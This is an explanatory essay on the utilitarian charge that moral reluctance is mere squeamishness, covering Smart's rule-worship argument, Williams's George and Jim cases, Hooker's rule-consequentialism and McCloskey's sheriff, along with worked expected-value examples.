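# The utilitarian charge that moral reluctance is mere squeamishness

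## The charge of squeamishness and the two cases that test it

In moral philosophy, the squeamishness charge is made against a person who refuses to do harm that would prevent something worse. The critic claims that the refusal rests only on an unpleasant feeling, which the person ought to overcome. The charge comes mainly from utilitarians, who judge conduct by its effect on welfare, but others can make it too.

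The standard text for the dispute is a short book, Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). J.J.C. Smart, a philosopher who taught in Australia, defended the theory in one half, and Bernard Williams, then at Cambridge, attacked it in the other. Williams's half contains two invented cases, about a chemist called George and a traveller called Jim. In Williams's words, a utilitarian might accuse Jim of "self-indulgent squeamishness" if he refused to act. Smart mostly made a different complaint, that people who keep a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good are worshipping the rule. People who turn down work on AI systems that they think dangerous can now expect to hear a version of the squeamishness charge.

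### Four terms

**Act-utilitarianism** is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total welfare. If a lie would leave people better off on the whole than either the truth or silence, an act-utilitarian thinks lying is right. Everyone's welfare counts equally, including the agent's own.

This is a standard for judging acts, and an act-utilitarian can accept it without calculating consequences before every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* offers the comparison of a golfer, who does not work through the physical laws governing the ball's flight before swinging. Smart thought that people should often act from habit or affection. He meant his standard for occasions when a person stops to deliberate, and George and Jim are both in that position.

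**Expected value** is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 30% chance of saving ten people, and otherwise none, has an expected value of three lives. It therefore has a higher expected value than a rescue that is certain to save one person, even though it will probably save no one. Smart held that the agent should aim at "maximizing the probable benefit", which is not the same as choosing the act that will probably turn out best. He conceded that nobody knows how to put a number on the chance of, say, a new war, and he thought that utilitarianism would lack a secure foundation until someone produced a theory of such probabilities.

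A **constraint** is a moral limit on what one may do to others, even to prevent a greater amount of the same harm. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for his organs, even to save five people whom would-be murderers have left dying. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) reserve the term for limits that do not come from special relationships, which excludes a parent's duty to a child. Philosophers who believe in constraints are called deontologists. Some think certain constraints hold whatever happens, while others would allow breaking a constraint to avert a catastrophe.

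**Negative responsibility** is the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. It implies that a passer-by who leaves a baby face down in a puddle is as responsible for its death as someone who held its head under the water. Williams argued that anyone who values only states of affairs must accept this doctrine. If only the state of the world matters, it makes no difference who brought it about, so a person is as responsible for harm they fail to stop someone else from doing as for harm they do themselves.

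### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist is not keen on it either. But the laboratory will not close if George refuses, and the post will certainly go to a contemporary of his who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

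Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he wanders into the square of a small town. Soldiers have tied twenty Indians against a wall. The captain explains that they are a random group of inhabitants, and that his men are about to shoot them to deter others from protesting against the government. Since Jim is a foreign guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun but sees that this would only get everyone killed, including him. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to take it.

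An act-utilitarian must conclude that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams added that, if the facts are as he describes them, an act-utilitarian must find both answers obvious. Most of the detail in the two cases rules out ways to avoid these conclusions. Jim cannot fight his way out, and he cannot claim that the captives would prefer him to refuse. George cannot argue that refusing will slow the research, since it will probably speed it up. Pointing to more distant bad effects, such as the example each man sets, does not help much either. Williams thought Jim's situation was too strange for anyone to follow his example, and that nobody would notice what George did because he was so obscure.

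Williams admitted that such stories beg questions. George's story arbitrarily leaves out other jobs he might take, and Jim's starts with him already in the square, which cuts off questions about how he got there.

A ban on killing does not by itself settle Jim's case or George's, which leaves room for the suspicion that the two men have only their feelings to go on. The surgeon's healthy patient would have lived if the surgeon had left him alone, but the man Jim shoots will die within minutes whatever Jim does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some deontologists do not count hastening a death that is already on its way as killing in the forbidden sense. They would let a rescuer cut the rope on a falling man who is about to drag the rescuer over the edge. Others look to the agent's intention, and for them the shot stays forbidden because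 Jim would be setting out to kill an innocent man. George's case is even less like the surgeon's. George would kill nobody, and at most he would help other people to kill later, which many deontologists treat as a separate matter.

Williams thought the act-utilitarian answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against the common reading of the stories as two plain counterexamples, since Williams half agrees with the utilitarian answer about Jim and so cannot be using that case to refute utilitarianism. He objected to how utilitarians reach their answers, because their reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, more than for what other people do.

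### The charge in steps

Set out as an argument, the squeamishness charge runs like this:

1. Of the acts open to the agent, the one he shrinks from has the best outcome.
2. The only thing that counts against it is his feeling about doing it.
3. One person's feeling weighs little against the harm at stake.
4. So his refusal is unjustified.

The conclusion follows if one grants that nobody is justified in refusing an act when the case for it easily outweighs the case against it. Many non-utilitarians would grant that, so anyone defending George or Jim has to dispute a premise.

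Premise 1 is about the facts. Jim has only the captain's word that the nineteen will go free, and George has only an older colleague's prediction about how hard a third man will work. Readers accept such things in a philosopher's example, but in real life someone has to ask how far to trust a forecast, and whether it needs to be especially reliable when acting on it means doing something the agent would otherwise never do.

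The dispute over premise 2 is about what a moral feeling is. It may be an experience like a headache, which matters only because it is unpleasant. Or it may be a fallible sign that the act is wrong, in which case the wrongness is what counts against the act and the premise is false. Anyone who believes in a constraint that covers the case will reject the premise straight away. Psychology matters too, because a feeling is poor evidence of wrongness if its causes have nothing to do with right and wrong.

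As for premise 3, Jim's case involves weighing nineteen lives against his own bad memories, while in George's case feelings make up a larger share of the considerations. But it is not clear that we should weigh only the single occasion. A man who could shoot a bound captive without a qualm would have that ability every other day of his life, and his neighbours might reasonably prefer him not to have it. One might also suspect that someone who gives great weight to his own distress cares more about avoiding guilt than about the captives.

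The conclusion still leaves open what to think of the person who refuses. Smart judged acts separately from motives. In his example, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 pulls a stranger out of a river and finds that he has rescued Hitler. Smart held that the act was wrong but the motive was one to encourage. An act-utilitarian could say something similar about Jim if he refuses to shoot.

### Squeamishness and its neighbours

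Merriam-Webster's definitions of *squeamish* range from "easily nauseated" to excessively scrupulous to afraid of doing things that might hurt. "Excessively" is already a judgment, so calling Jim squeamish in the second sense assumes that he minds more than he should, which the argument was meant to prove.

Two medical students stand over the same body. The first thinks dissection is a good thing and wishes she could get on with it, but she cannot make the first cut because her hands shake and the smell turns her stomach. The second has steady hands, but he refuses to cut because he has learned that the dead man never agreed to leave his body to the school. She is squeamish, while he has a scruple, meaning that he believes the act would be wrong and can give a reason that other people can examine. Practice would probably cure her squeamishness, but it would not answer his objection. A signed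 consent form would satisfy him, though her hands would still shake. If a classmate offered to take over the scalpel, she would be grateful, but he would object to the classmate cutting too.

Reactions like hers are common and tend to fade. *Emotional distress among medical students before and after the first exposure* cites a Jordanian survey in which 28.8% of students reported fear and 19.3% palpitations, and a Romanian one in which such responses had declined by the second semester. In *Anatomical dissection influences emotions of podiatry students*, the average anxiety score fell from 16.9 before the first session to 10.9 after it, though some of that drop must be relief that the session was over. Consent matters to students too. One student interviewed for *Emotional experiences of medical students during cadaver dissection* called the donor her first patient. She said that because he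 had wanted her to become a good doctor, she felt a responsibility like a physician's toward living patients.

Fading doesn't distinguish squeamishness from moral scruples, because scruples can fade too. *Relationship of creative projects in anatomy to medical student professionalism* quotes a student who was angry when her lab partner cut into the breast of the body they shared. She called the act "violent and violating". Unlike nausea, her feeling contained an accusation, whether right or wrong. Yet the sense of sacrilege was much more frequent in the students' early projects than in their later ones. Perhaps they came to see that nothing was wrong, or perhaps they just got used to dissection, and the decline alone doesn't show which.

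The word "scruple" does not guarantee good sense either. In Catholic moral theology it can mean nearly the opposite. Catholic Answers gives St Alphonsus's description of a person who, for trifling reasons, keeps fearing sin where there is none. A scruple in the ordinary sense differs from squeamishness because the person believes the act is wrong, but that belief may be mistaken.

Several other states can look the same from outside. Suppose that Jim lowers the gun. The bystanders see one refusal, but it could have any of these explanations:

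| What holds Jim back | What he thinks | What would free him to shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Squeamishness | He ought to shoot, but he cannot bear to be the one who does it | Getting used to such acts |
| Scruple | It is wrong to shoot a helpless man, even for this | A good argument that it is not wrong |
| Physical disgust | The blood will make him sick | Distance, or not having to look |
| Cowardice | The dead man's family may come after him | Safe passage out of town |
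| Fear of blame | People at home will call him a murderer | A guarantee of secrecy |
| Doubt about the facts | The captain is lying and will kill the rest anyway | Proof that the captain keeps his word |

Real people are usually in several of these states at once and may not know which is decisive, but the differences still matter to the charge. The charge is fair if Jim believes that he ought to shoot but cannot face it. If he doubts the captain, he may be a good act-utilitarian who thinks that shooting would save nobody. If he has a scruple, telling him that his feelings matter little compared with nineteen lives does not answer him, because he did not offer his feelings as the reason.

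Williams says little about what goes on in Jim's mind, but he has George say that he cannot take the job because he is opposed to chemical and biological warfare. George does not mention nausea, danger or what other people will think. A critic who calls him squeamish therefore has to show that his opposition to these weapons gives him no reason to refuse to help develop them once he knows that the work will go ahead without him, and probably faster. Evidence that the work would make him miserable would not be enough.

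## Smart's argument: rule worship and the discounting of moral feelings

Smart's complaint about rules predates his book with Williams. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) compared two theories called utilitarianism. "Extreme" utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences. "Restricted" utilitarians use consequences only to choose rules, and then judge acts by whether they follow the rules. Smart later adopted Richard Brandt's terms, act-utilitarianism and rule-utilitarianism. He admitted that the 1956 text contained "bad errors" and recommended a later version, but he stood by the original's main argument.

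In 1956 Smart was arguing against other utilitarians, the rule-utilitarians, who held that an act is right if it accords with rules whose general acceptance or observance would have the best consequences. Their view had recently become fashionable, partly because it seemed to explain why people feel bound by a promise even when breaking it would do some good. Smart thought that it might describe how people often think about morality, but that it was "monstrous" as an account of how they ought to think.

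### The almanac

Smart expected act-utilitarians to follow ordinary moral rules most of the time, because people often have to act in a hurry and tend to calculate in their own favour. In one of his examples, an unhappily married man is deciding whether to divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the correct act-utilitarian answer if he doesn't try to work it out. Smart considered such rules good "rules of thumb", but thought they could not by themselves justify any act.

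Suppose, then, that following a certain rule gives the best result in 99% of cases. Anyone who is short of time or doubts their own impartiality should follow it. But imagine someone who has worked out the consequences, has complete faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knows that on this occasion breaking the rule will prevent some misery. Smart thought that keeping the rule in that situation would turn it into "a sort of idol". He called this "superstitious rule-worship". (In 1973 he referred readers to an essay by I. M. Crombie, published twenty years earlier, for the idea of rule worship.)

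Smart developed the point with an example from John Stuart Mill, who had compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac. The almanac's tables save sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart replied that the real almanac always agrees with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. He therefore imagined a world in which the sun, moon and planets occasionally behave oddly, so that the tables give a ship's correct position 99% of the time and a long calculation from the original data gives it every time. A busy navigator would sensibly use the tables, but one who had done the long calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to follow the tables when the two disagreed. Smart pictured a race of sailors who revered their almanac so much that they threw overboard anyone who mentioned direct calculation.

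Rule-utilitarians might answer that following the rule belongs to a class of acts that usually do good. Smart thought this was like picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had been picked.

The almanac example works well against a rule-utilitarian, who agrees that rules exist to make people's lives go better. It works less well against someone who thinks that rules express what we owe to each other. A navigator's only reason to consult his almanac is to find out where he is, whereas a man who has made a promise may think he owes something to the person he made it to.

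Smart did take on opponents of this second kind in his half of Smart and Williams's book. His main example was the Oxford philosopher Sir David Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, including a duty to keep promises, which we must weigh against each other when they conflict. Smart could accuse rule-utilitarians of inconsistency because they recommend rules for the sake of human happiness, then keep them even when breaking them would produce more happiness. He could not accuse Ross of this, since Ross never claimed that happiness was the point of keeping promises. Smart suggested instead that deontologists must answer a charge of heartlessness, because they apparently prefer obeying a rule to preventing avoidable suffering.

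Smart acknowledged that this argument was persuasion, not proof. Ross believed that we can see certain moral principles to be true. If so, Smart conceded, Ross could regard a clash with human welfare as a sentimental worry. Smart himself held that moral principles express our attitudes, a view called non-cognitivism. He thought that once we accept this view, a basic duty to keep promises starts to look like a mere social convention. He found it harder to argue against a deontologist who only wanted to add principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian one.

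### How reliable the calculation has to be

Smart's navigator has a method that never fails, and Smart realised that his argument depended heavily on this. He said that a navigator who was likely enough to slip in the long calculation might do better to trust the tables, and that an act-utilitarian who suspects himself of bias might similarly do better to keep the rule. He did not say how likely an error would have to be, but we can work out some examples from his figure of 99%.

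Suppose a rule applies on 10,000 occasions. Breaking it would do more good on 100 of them, and keeping it would do more good on the other 9,900. Someone who calculates the consequences each time spots 95 of the 100 real exceptions, but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases, or 495, for exceptions. She will therefore think she has found an exception 590 times and be right on 95 of them, or about 16%. If she mistook only 0.1% of the ordinary cases for exceptions, she would have about ten false alarms, and about 91% of the exceptions she identified would be real.

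| Out of 10,000 occasions | False alarms in 5% of ordinary cases | False alarms in 0.1% of ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions she spots | 95 | 95 |
| Ordinary cases she takes for exceptions | 495 | about 10 |
| Chance that an exception she finds is real | 16% | 91% |
| Wrong choices if she always follows her calculation | 500 | about 15 |
| Wrong choices if she always keeps the rule | 100 | 100 |

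With the higher rate of false alarms, she would make five times as many wrong choices by acting on her calculations as by keeping the rule without thinking. If a second person who is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, also finds an exception, the chance that it is real rises from 16% to about 78%. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a source of error, like two navigators using the same faulty sextant.

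Counting wrong choices treats every mistake as equally bad, and often they aren't. Let *p* be the chance that the exception is real, *G* the good she would do by breaking the rule if it is, and *L* the harm she would do by breaking it if it isn't. Breaking the rule has the higher expected value when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

When *p* is 16%, *G* has to be more than about 5.2 times *L*, but when *p* is 91%, it only has to be more than about a tenth of *L*. So she can have a good case for acting on the exception even if she is probably wrong about it, for instance when being right would save twenty lives and being wrong would cause one death. If a mistake would be disastrous, she can have a good case for keeping the rule even though she is probably right about the exception.

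The formula is harder to use than it looks, because she usually estimates *G* with the same calculation that led her to think she had found an exception. If she tends to overestimate how much good her plans will do, she will see exceptions that aren't there and think they are important. An enormous estimated benefit may therefore be a sign of error as well as a reason to act despite the risk of error.

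Smart said something similar about tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of a future Utopia. He accepted that it would be right to cause tens of millions of deaths if we knew that this was the only way to save hundreds of millions of people from death and greater misery. He compared it to a battalion commander sacrificing a patrol to save a company. But he thought the tyrants were wrong about the facts and confused probabilities with certainties. He believed that large-scale predictions about the future were impossible, and that only a madman would sacrifice the present "in a big way" for something so uncertain.

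The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had gone further, arguing on act-utilitarian grounds that nobody should ever reason as an act-utilitarian in a concrete case. Smart thought that Moore exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and people's unconscious bias, but he said that Moore's attitude had a rational basis and was different from rule worship. The charge therefore applies to someone who would keep a rule even if she were sure that breaking it would have better consequences, but not to someone who keeps it because she distrusts her own calculations. An observer will often be unable to tell which of these people he is dealing with.

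### The secret promise

Smart's other well-known example is a promise to a dying man. Critics of utilitarianism had been using such promises for years. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, mentions a version by Ross, in which two men are dying alone, and one by E. F. Carritt, set at the North Pole. If nobody else knows about a promise, breaking it can't weaken public trust in promises. Yet the promise still seems as binding as any other, and the critics concluded that utilitarians could not explain why.

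Smart accepted the description of the case and drew the opposite conclusion. In his version, he has promised a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart admitted that breaking it would slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises. He would also have to lie whenever anyone asked about the dead man's wishes, which he would find unpleasant because he was habitually truthful. He was "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. But he said the question was what he ought to do, and he answered that he ought to give the money to the hospital. He added that if other people found out, perhaps from a note in a bottle, it would be rational for them to condemn him.

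Smart counts his reluctance to break the promise twice in this calculation, as a useful habit that he would be sorry to damage and as a source of psychological tension. He doesn't consider whether it might be a sign that he owes the dead man something. The squeamishness charge depends on treating feelings the same way.

In 1973 Smart made the example more emotive. The money now buys an X-ray machine for the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and he asks the reader to think of the people dying from painful tumours whom it could have saved. This makes keeping the promise harder to defend, but Ross could agree that saving lives is a weightier duty than keeping a promise to a jockey club. To disagree with Ross about promises as such, Smart needs a case in which the hospital would do only slightly more good than the club.

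The American philosopher John Rawls had offered a different answer to the critics a year before Smart's article. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it. We can defend the practice of promising by its good consequences. It lets people settle the future in advance and plan together, which it could not do if people who had made promises remained free to do whatever seemed best when the time came. So for someone who has made a promise, Rawls wrote, "weighing the case on its merits is not open to him".

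He compared this to playing a game. A chess player can argue that chess would be more interesting with different rules, but she can't give that as her reason for moving a rook diagonally. Promising does allow some excuses, and Rawls thought one might be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But if a man said only that breaking his promise was best on the whole, we would wonder whether he knew what a promise was.

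If Rawls is right, a person can keep an inconvenient promise for good utilitarian reasons, without rule worship. But Smart could still ask why she should follow the practice when she could do more good by secretly departing from it. He argued this way about traffic rules, holding that the British rule of driving on the left is a reason to drive on the left only because it indicates what other drivers will probably do. In a country of "super-anarchists" who always did the opposite of what they were told, he thought we should ignore the rule and drive on the right.

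Rawls's reply is also less useful for some kinds of reluctance than for others. Promises and legal punishments exist only because people follow certain rules, so it makes sense to ask what those rules allow. But a person can shoot a captive without taking part in any practice, so Jim can't explain a refusal to shoot by saying that he has joined an institution that rules out the captain's offer.

### Collapse

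In 1965 the philosopher David Lyons described a different problem for rule-utilitarians. If breaking a rule would do more good in certain circumstances, they should replace it with a rule that makes an exception for those circumstances. If they keep doing this, their rules will end up requiring exactly what act-utilitarianism requires. Smart suspected that they would end up with just one rule, the act-utilitarian "maximize probable benefit". Nobody can foresee every situation, so he thought no other rule was sure to give the right answers. Rule-utilitarians thus seem to have to choose between keeping their rules simple, which Smart would call rule worship, and adding exceptions until they have become act-utilitarians.

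Brad Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Reading, has given the best-known reply. He defends rule-consequentialism, a broader theory whose supporters may care about things besides welfare, such as fairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023), he compares rules by asking what would happen if people taught and accepted them. A ban on stealing with dozens of exceptions would be hard to learn. It would also tempt people to look for an exception whenever they wanted something, and owners would feel less secure. Hooker then imagines two codes, one simple and one complicated. Once accepted, the complicated code produces five more units of good than the simple one. But teaching it uses up seven units, while teaching the simple code uses up one, so the simple code comes out one unit ahead. People who follow the simple code will still sometimes do less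 good than they could have.

This prevents the collapse, but it brings back Smart's question of why anyone should follow the simple code when she knows she could do more good by breaking it. Hooker answers that maximising the good need not be her overriding aim. She may want to act in a way she can defend impartially, and believe that following rules chosen for their consequences is the best way to do so. Smart had presumed that a rule-utilitarian's ultimate concern was human happiness, but a person with the motives Hooker describes can keep the rule without inconsistency.

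Hooker admits that this defence is less secure if people accept the theory because they are already committed to producing good consequences. He prefers to argue that rule-consequentialism gives the best impartial explanation of moral rules that we find plausible anyway. But that argument relies on the kind of ordinary moral conviction that Smart wanted philosophers to distrust, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who shares his outlook.

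Philosophers still disagree about whether Hooker succeeds. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, criticized his attempt to avoid both collapse and inconsistency. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, judged that Hooker's reply defeated the most common versions of the inconsistency objection. Hooker (2026) returns to the charges of collapse, incoherence and rule worship in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*.

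Hooker separately answers the complaint that rule-consequentialists would keep their rules even when this was obviously disastrous. He says the best set of rules would include one requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. This doesn't turn the theory back into act-consequentialism, because the rule applies only when a great deal more is at stake than usual. It would not allow Smart to break his promise just because the hospital would make slightly better use of the money. But Hooker suggests that what counts as a disaster may depend on which other rule one would have to break, and he concedes that the theory may need to be clearer about this. It isn't obvious whether saving nineteen people would justify Jim in shooting one.

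### Testing feelings by principles

When a moral principle requires something that seems plainly wrong in a particular case, most of us count that against the principle. Smart was inclined to count it against ordinary moral thinking instead. In 1956 he said that newspaper letters about capital punishment were enough to show that ordinary moral thinking was partly superstitious, partly bad and partly confused. In the last section of his contribution to Smart and Williams, he recalled that when utilitarianism and ordinary moral thinking conflicted, his reaction used to be "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness".

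Smart thought that utilitarianism itself expressed a feeling, benevolence towards everyone, and that he could win people over only by appealing to it. He had nothing against feelings in general, but he wanted to know which should give way when they conflict. He proposed that we judge our reactions to particular cases by our most general attitude.

One of his reasons was that reactions to particular cases can rest on misleading resemblances to other cases. A person who recoils from breaking the desert-island promise may be responding to the harm that broken promises normally do, even though breaking this one would not do that harm. Another was that many of our anti-utilitarian feelings may come from our moral conditioning in childhood, so we should discount them as far as possible. This second reason is an early example of a debunking argument, an argument that a belief or feeling deserves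 no trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is correct.

Smart immediately pointed out a weakness in the second reason, which is that our approval of utilitarianism may also be the result of conditioning. Parents teach their children to think of other people's happiness, just as they teach them to keep promises. He added that if benevolence turned out to be natural and the other feelings artificial, some people might be more willing to side with benevolence, but this would not show that it was correct.

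Smart also considered an analogy with science. Scientists can reasonably give up a theory that conflicts with observations, because observations are usually more firmly based than theories. He saw no reason to give feelings about particular cases the same priority over general moral principles. If moral judgments express attitudes, as he believed, then a reaction to a single case is one more attitude, and it isn't clear why it should outweigh a general one.

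But it isn't clear why the general attitude should have priority either. Smart said that in some moods he found the utilitarian principle more appealing than particular moral rules "precisely because it is so general". Generality can make a principle easy to accept before we know what it involves. Someone may agree that morality is about making people happy without having thought of a case where it would require something terrible. When he hears of one, he learns more about what he has agreed to, and it seems reasonable for him to think again. Smart also admitted that he tended somewhat to test principles by their applications, and that he could not fully decide between the two methods.

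### The sheriff

The case that troubled Smart most came from H. J. McCloskey, a critic of utilitarian theories of punishment. In a small town, riots that will kill hundreds of people are about to break out, and the sheriff can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. McCloskey argued that a utilitarian must tell the sheriff to do it. Smart was probably answering McCloskey's *A Note on Utilitarian Punishment* (1963), a one-page discussion note in the journal *Mind*.

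Doubting the sheriff's forecast doesn't easily let a utilitarian avoid the conclusion that he should frame the man. If riots would kill 200 people but have only a 16% chance of happening without the execution, framing him still saves about 31 lives on average, after subtracting his own. This counts only these deaths and assumes that the execution would certainly prevent the riots. A utilitarian would do better to point to the danger of discovery. Smart said that if people found out, they would lose confidence in the law, which could be far worse than the deaths of hundreds of citizens. If that loss of confidence were as bad as a thousand deaths, a one-in-25 chance of discovery would be enough to make framing the man the worse choice. But McCloskey could reply that his sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out, and Smart agreed that one can always strengthen the story in this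 way.

Rawls had already responded to a similar example, in which the authorities hang an innocent man to deter a wave of cruel crimes. He asked who would have the power to decide this, and he imagined an institution, which he called "telishment", that let officials condemn innocent people whenever they thought it would benefit society. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, or whether they themselves might be next. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian would almost certainly reject it.

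His argument works best if the public knows that the institution exists, but McCloskey points out that it might be secret. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (1965), McCloskey argued that rule-utilitarianism leads to unjust punishments just as act-utilitarianism does. Smart agreed that adopting rule-utilitarianism would not help. In *Utilitarianism and Punishment* (1991), he still cited McCloskey on this point, noting the argument that a practice of secretly punishing the innocent could conceivably have the best consequences.

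Smart accepted that, if the facts were as McCloskey described them, the sheriff ought to frame the man. McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew who was "happy" to say this. Smart protested that the word made him look "a most reprehensible person". He was not happy about it and hoped that such a situation would never arise, but he was also unhappy with the alternative, which could mean letting hundreds of people die painfully. He doubted that anyone could balance a serious injustice against hundreds of deaths, and he thought it possible that no ethical theory would satisfy all of a person's moral attitudes. The example made him "somewhat sympathetic" to testing principles by feelings, though he still thought that a consistent utilitarian had to accept its conclusion.

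Smart writes about squeamishness in this discussion, and he treats it as a trait that a utilitarian might have reason to value, since a man who could bring himself to frame an innocent person would be dangerous. The word does not appear in his 1956 article, where he accuses his opponents of superstition and confusion. In 1973 he adds the charge of heartlessness, which is almost the opposite of squeamishness.

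The wording of the stronger charge, self-indulgent squeamishness, is Williams's. He described it as a familiar weapon of utilitarians but did not say which of them had used it, and he examined the accusation of self-indulgence at greater length in a separate essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. Among later writers, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have come closest to defending the charge. They argue that the causes of our aversion to doing harm give us reason to distrust it.

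## Williams's reply: a moral feeling is more than an unpleasant experience

Williams discussed squeamishness while arguing against one way a utilitarian might avoid an unwelcome conclusion. A utilitarian who dislikes the idea of George taking the job, or of Jim shooting a captive, may look for further bad consequences that would reverse the verdict. The psychological harm to the person who acts is an obvious candidate. If Jim will have nightmares for the rest of his life and his guilt will wreck his marriage, perhaps refusing does more good on balance.

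In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams argued that this could not work. Suppose Jim will feel guilty because he thinks he has done wrong. Leaving the guilt aside, shooting has the better consequences, so by utilitarian standards it is right and his guilt rests on a mistake. Or suppose he will feel terrible whatever he does. A utilitarian can reply that such feelings do nobody any good, that giving them a lot of weight encourages them, and that they are only one man's feelings. Williams then introduced the accusation of self-indulgent squeamishness, which he called a powerful weapon, and he wanted to be clear about what it could and could not do.

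### The dilemma

Williams argued that the accusation of squeamishness achieves very little, whether or not Jim looks at his situation from a utilitarian point of view.

Suppose Jim is horrified at the idea of shooting a bound man and takes his horror as a sign that it would be wrong. Williams calls such feelings "emotional expressions of a thought". The critic wants Jim to treat the horror as an unpleasant experience, like nausea, that matters little compared with nineteen lives. But Jim is trying to decide whether it would be wrong to shoot, and he can't settle that by measuring how unpleasant he would find it. His thought that shooting would be wrong may be false, but the critic has given him no reason to believe that it is.

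Now suppose he does see things as a utilitarian. Then the critic is telling him something he already believes, that his horror is one unpleasant experience among many and is trivial compared with what the captives stand to lose.

Suppose a juror is uneasy about convicting because nobody has checked the defendant's alibi. Another juror tells him that his unease is a small thing compared with the safety of the public. As an experience, the unease is small and will soon pass, but it is about the alibi, which the other juror has not addressed.

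Williams concluded that the accusation is only an invitation to look at one's feelings from the utilitarian point of view, not "a hitherto neglected consideration". People may have reasons to decline the invitation. The second premise in the four-step version of the charge was that only the agent's feeling about doing the act counts against it. Jim has no reason to accept that unless he has already given up the idea that the act is wrong.

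The dilemma leaves out some people. The medical student who thinks dissection is a good thing but cannot make the first cut need not be a utilitarian, yet she agrees that her reluctance is just an obstacle. Calling her squeamish is accurate and might help, since people sometimes need a push to do what they already think they should. Other people have never asked themselves why they object to something, and some of them might find no reasons if they did. Williams allowed that the accusation could prompt them to consider how seriously they think the act is wrong, and for what reasons.

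Williams added a footnote about Smart, who held that moral principles depend on our attitudes or feelings. If Smart is right, Jim's horror at an act is part of what it is for him to think the act wrong, not just a sign that he thinks so. Smart could still argue that a general feeling of benevolence should prevail over it, but he could not dismiss Jim's horror as only a feeling.

### Why the accusation is unsettling

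Williams thought that the accusation, though weak as an argument, could unnerve people who aren't utilitarians. His explanation was that our moral feelings, and our sense of what we could or could not "live with", are part of our moral relation to the world. Someone who comes to see them purely as a utilitarian would, as "happenings outside one's moral self", loses his sense of who he is morally. Williams called this losing one's integrity "in the most literal way". He meant integrity in its old sense of wholeness, which a person can lack without being dishonest or corrupt.

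The word "self-indulgent" is also hurtful in itself, because it suggests that Jim would be letting people die to spare himself. Williams pointed out that anyone can make this accusation, but that a consistent utilitarian cannot make some versions of it, such as those that rely on the idea that self-indulgence is dishonourable. A utilitarian can object to the nineteen extra deaths, but not to dishonour in itself, because dishonour is not a quantity of welfare. Part of the accusation's power may therefore come from moral ideas that a strict utilitarian does not share. Williams later wrote a separate paper on whether refusals like Jim's are self-indulgent.

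He also noticed that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, while the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's. Williams doubted that a utilitarian could describe this difference. A utilitarian can count the distress that George's wife would feel if he became a different man, but she might also care about what he becomes for its own sake.

### The prejudiced majority

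So far Williams had granted that a utilitarian might give Jim's feelings a little weight. He then offered what he considered a strong argument that a strict utilitarian should give them none.

Williams imagined a society with a small racial minority that does no particular harm and brings no great benefit. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they hate seeing these people or even knowing they are there. Someone proposes removing them. Attempts to change the majority's attitudes would be slow and would probably fail.

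Williams gave no figures, but a simple example shows how the calculation could go wrong. If 10,000 people would each gain one unit of comfort from the minority's removal, and the 50 people removed would each lose 100 units, the gains would total 10,000 and the losses 5,000, so the calculation would favor removal. It would favor removal even more strongly if the majority were more prejudiced.

A utilitarian will want to avoid this result, and Williams thought there was a good utilitarian way to do so. The majority's distress comes from an attitude that has no utilitarian justification. A thoroughgoing utilitarian would not have such feelings, or would discount them if he did, so it seems reasonable for him to discount them in other people too. He can adopt the principle of ignoring any pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

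Discounting feelings that are irrational by utilitarian standards protects the minority, but it also means discounting George's and Jim's distress. If, leaving aside the agent's bad feelings, taking the job or shooting the captive has the best results, those feelings are irrational by the same standards.

| | If all distress counts | If distress based on non-utilitarian views counts for nothing |
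|---|---|---|
| The prejudiced majority | Removing the minority can come out best | The majority's discomfort gives no reason to remove anyone |
| Jim | His horror slightly weakens the case for shooting | His horror makes no difference |
| George | Years of misery might tip the balance towards refusing | His misery makes no difference |

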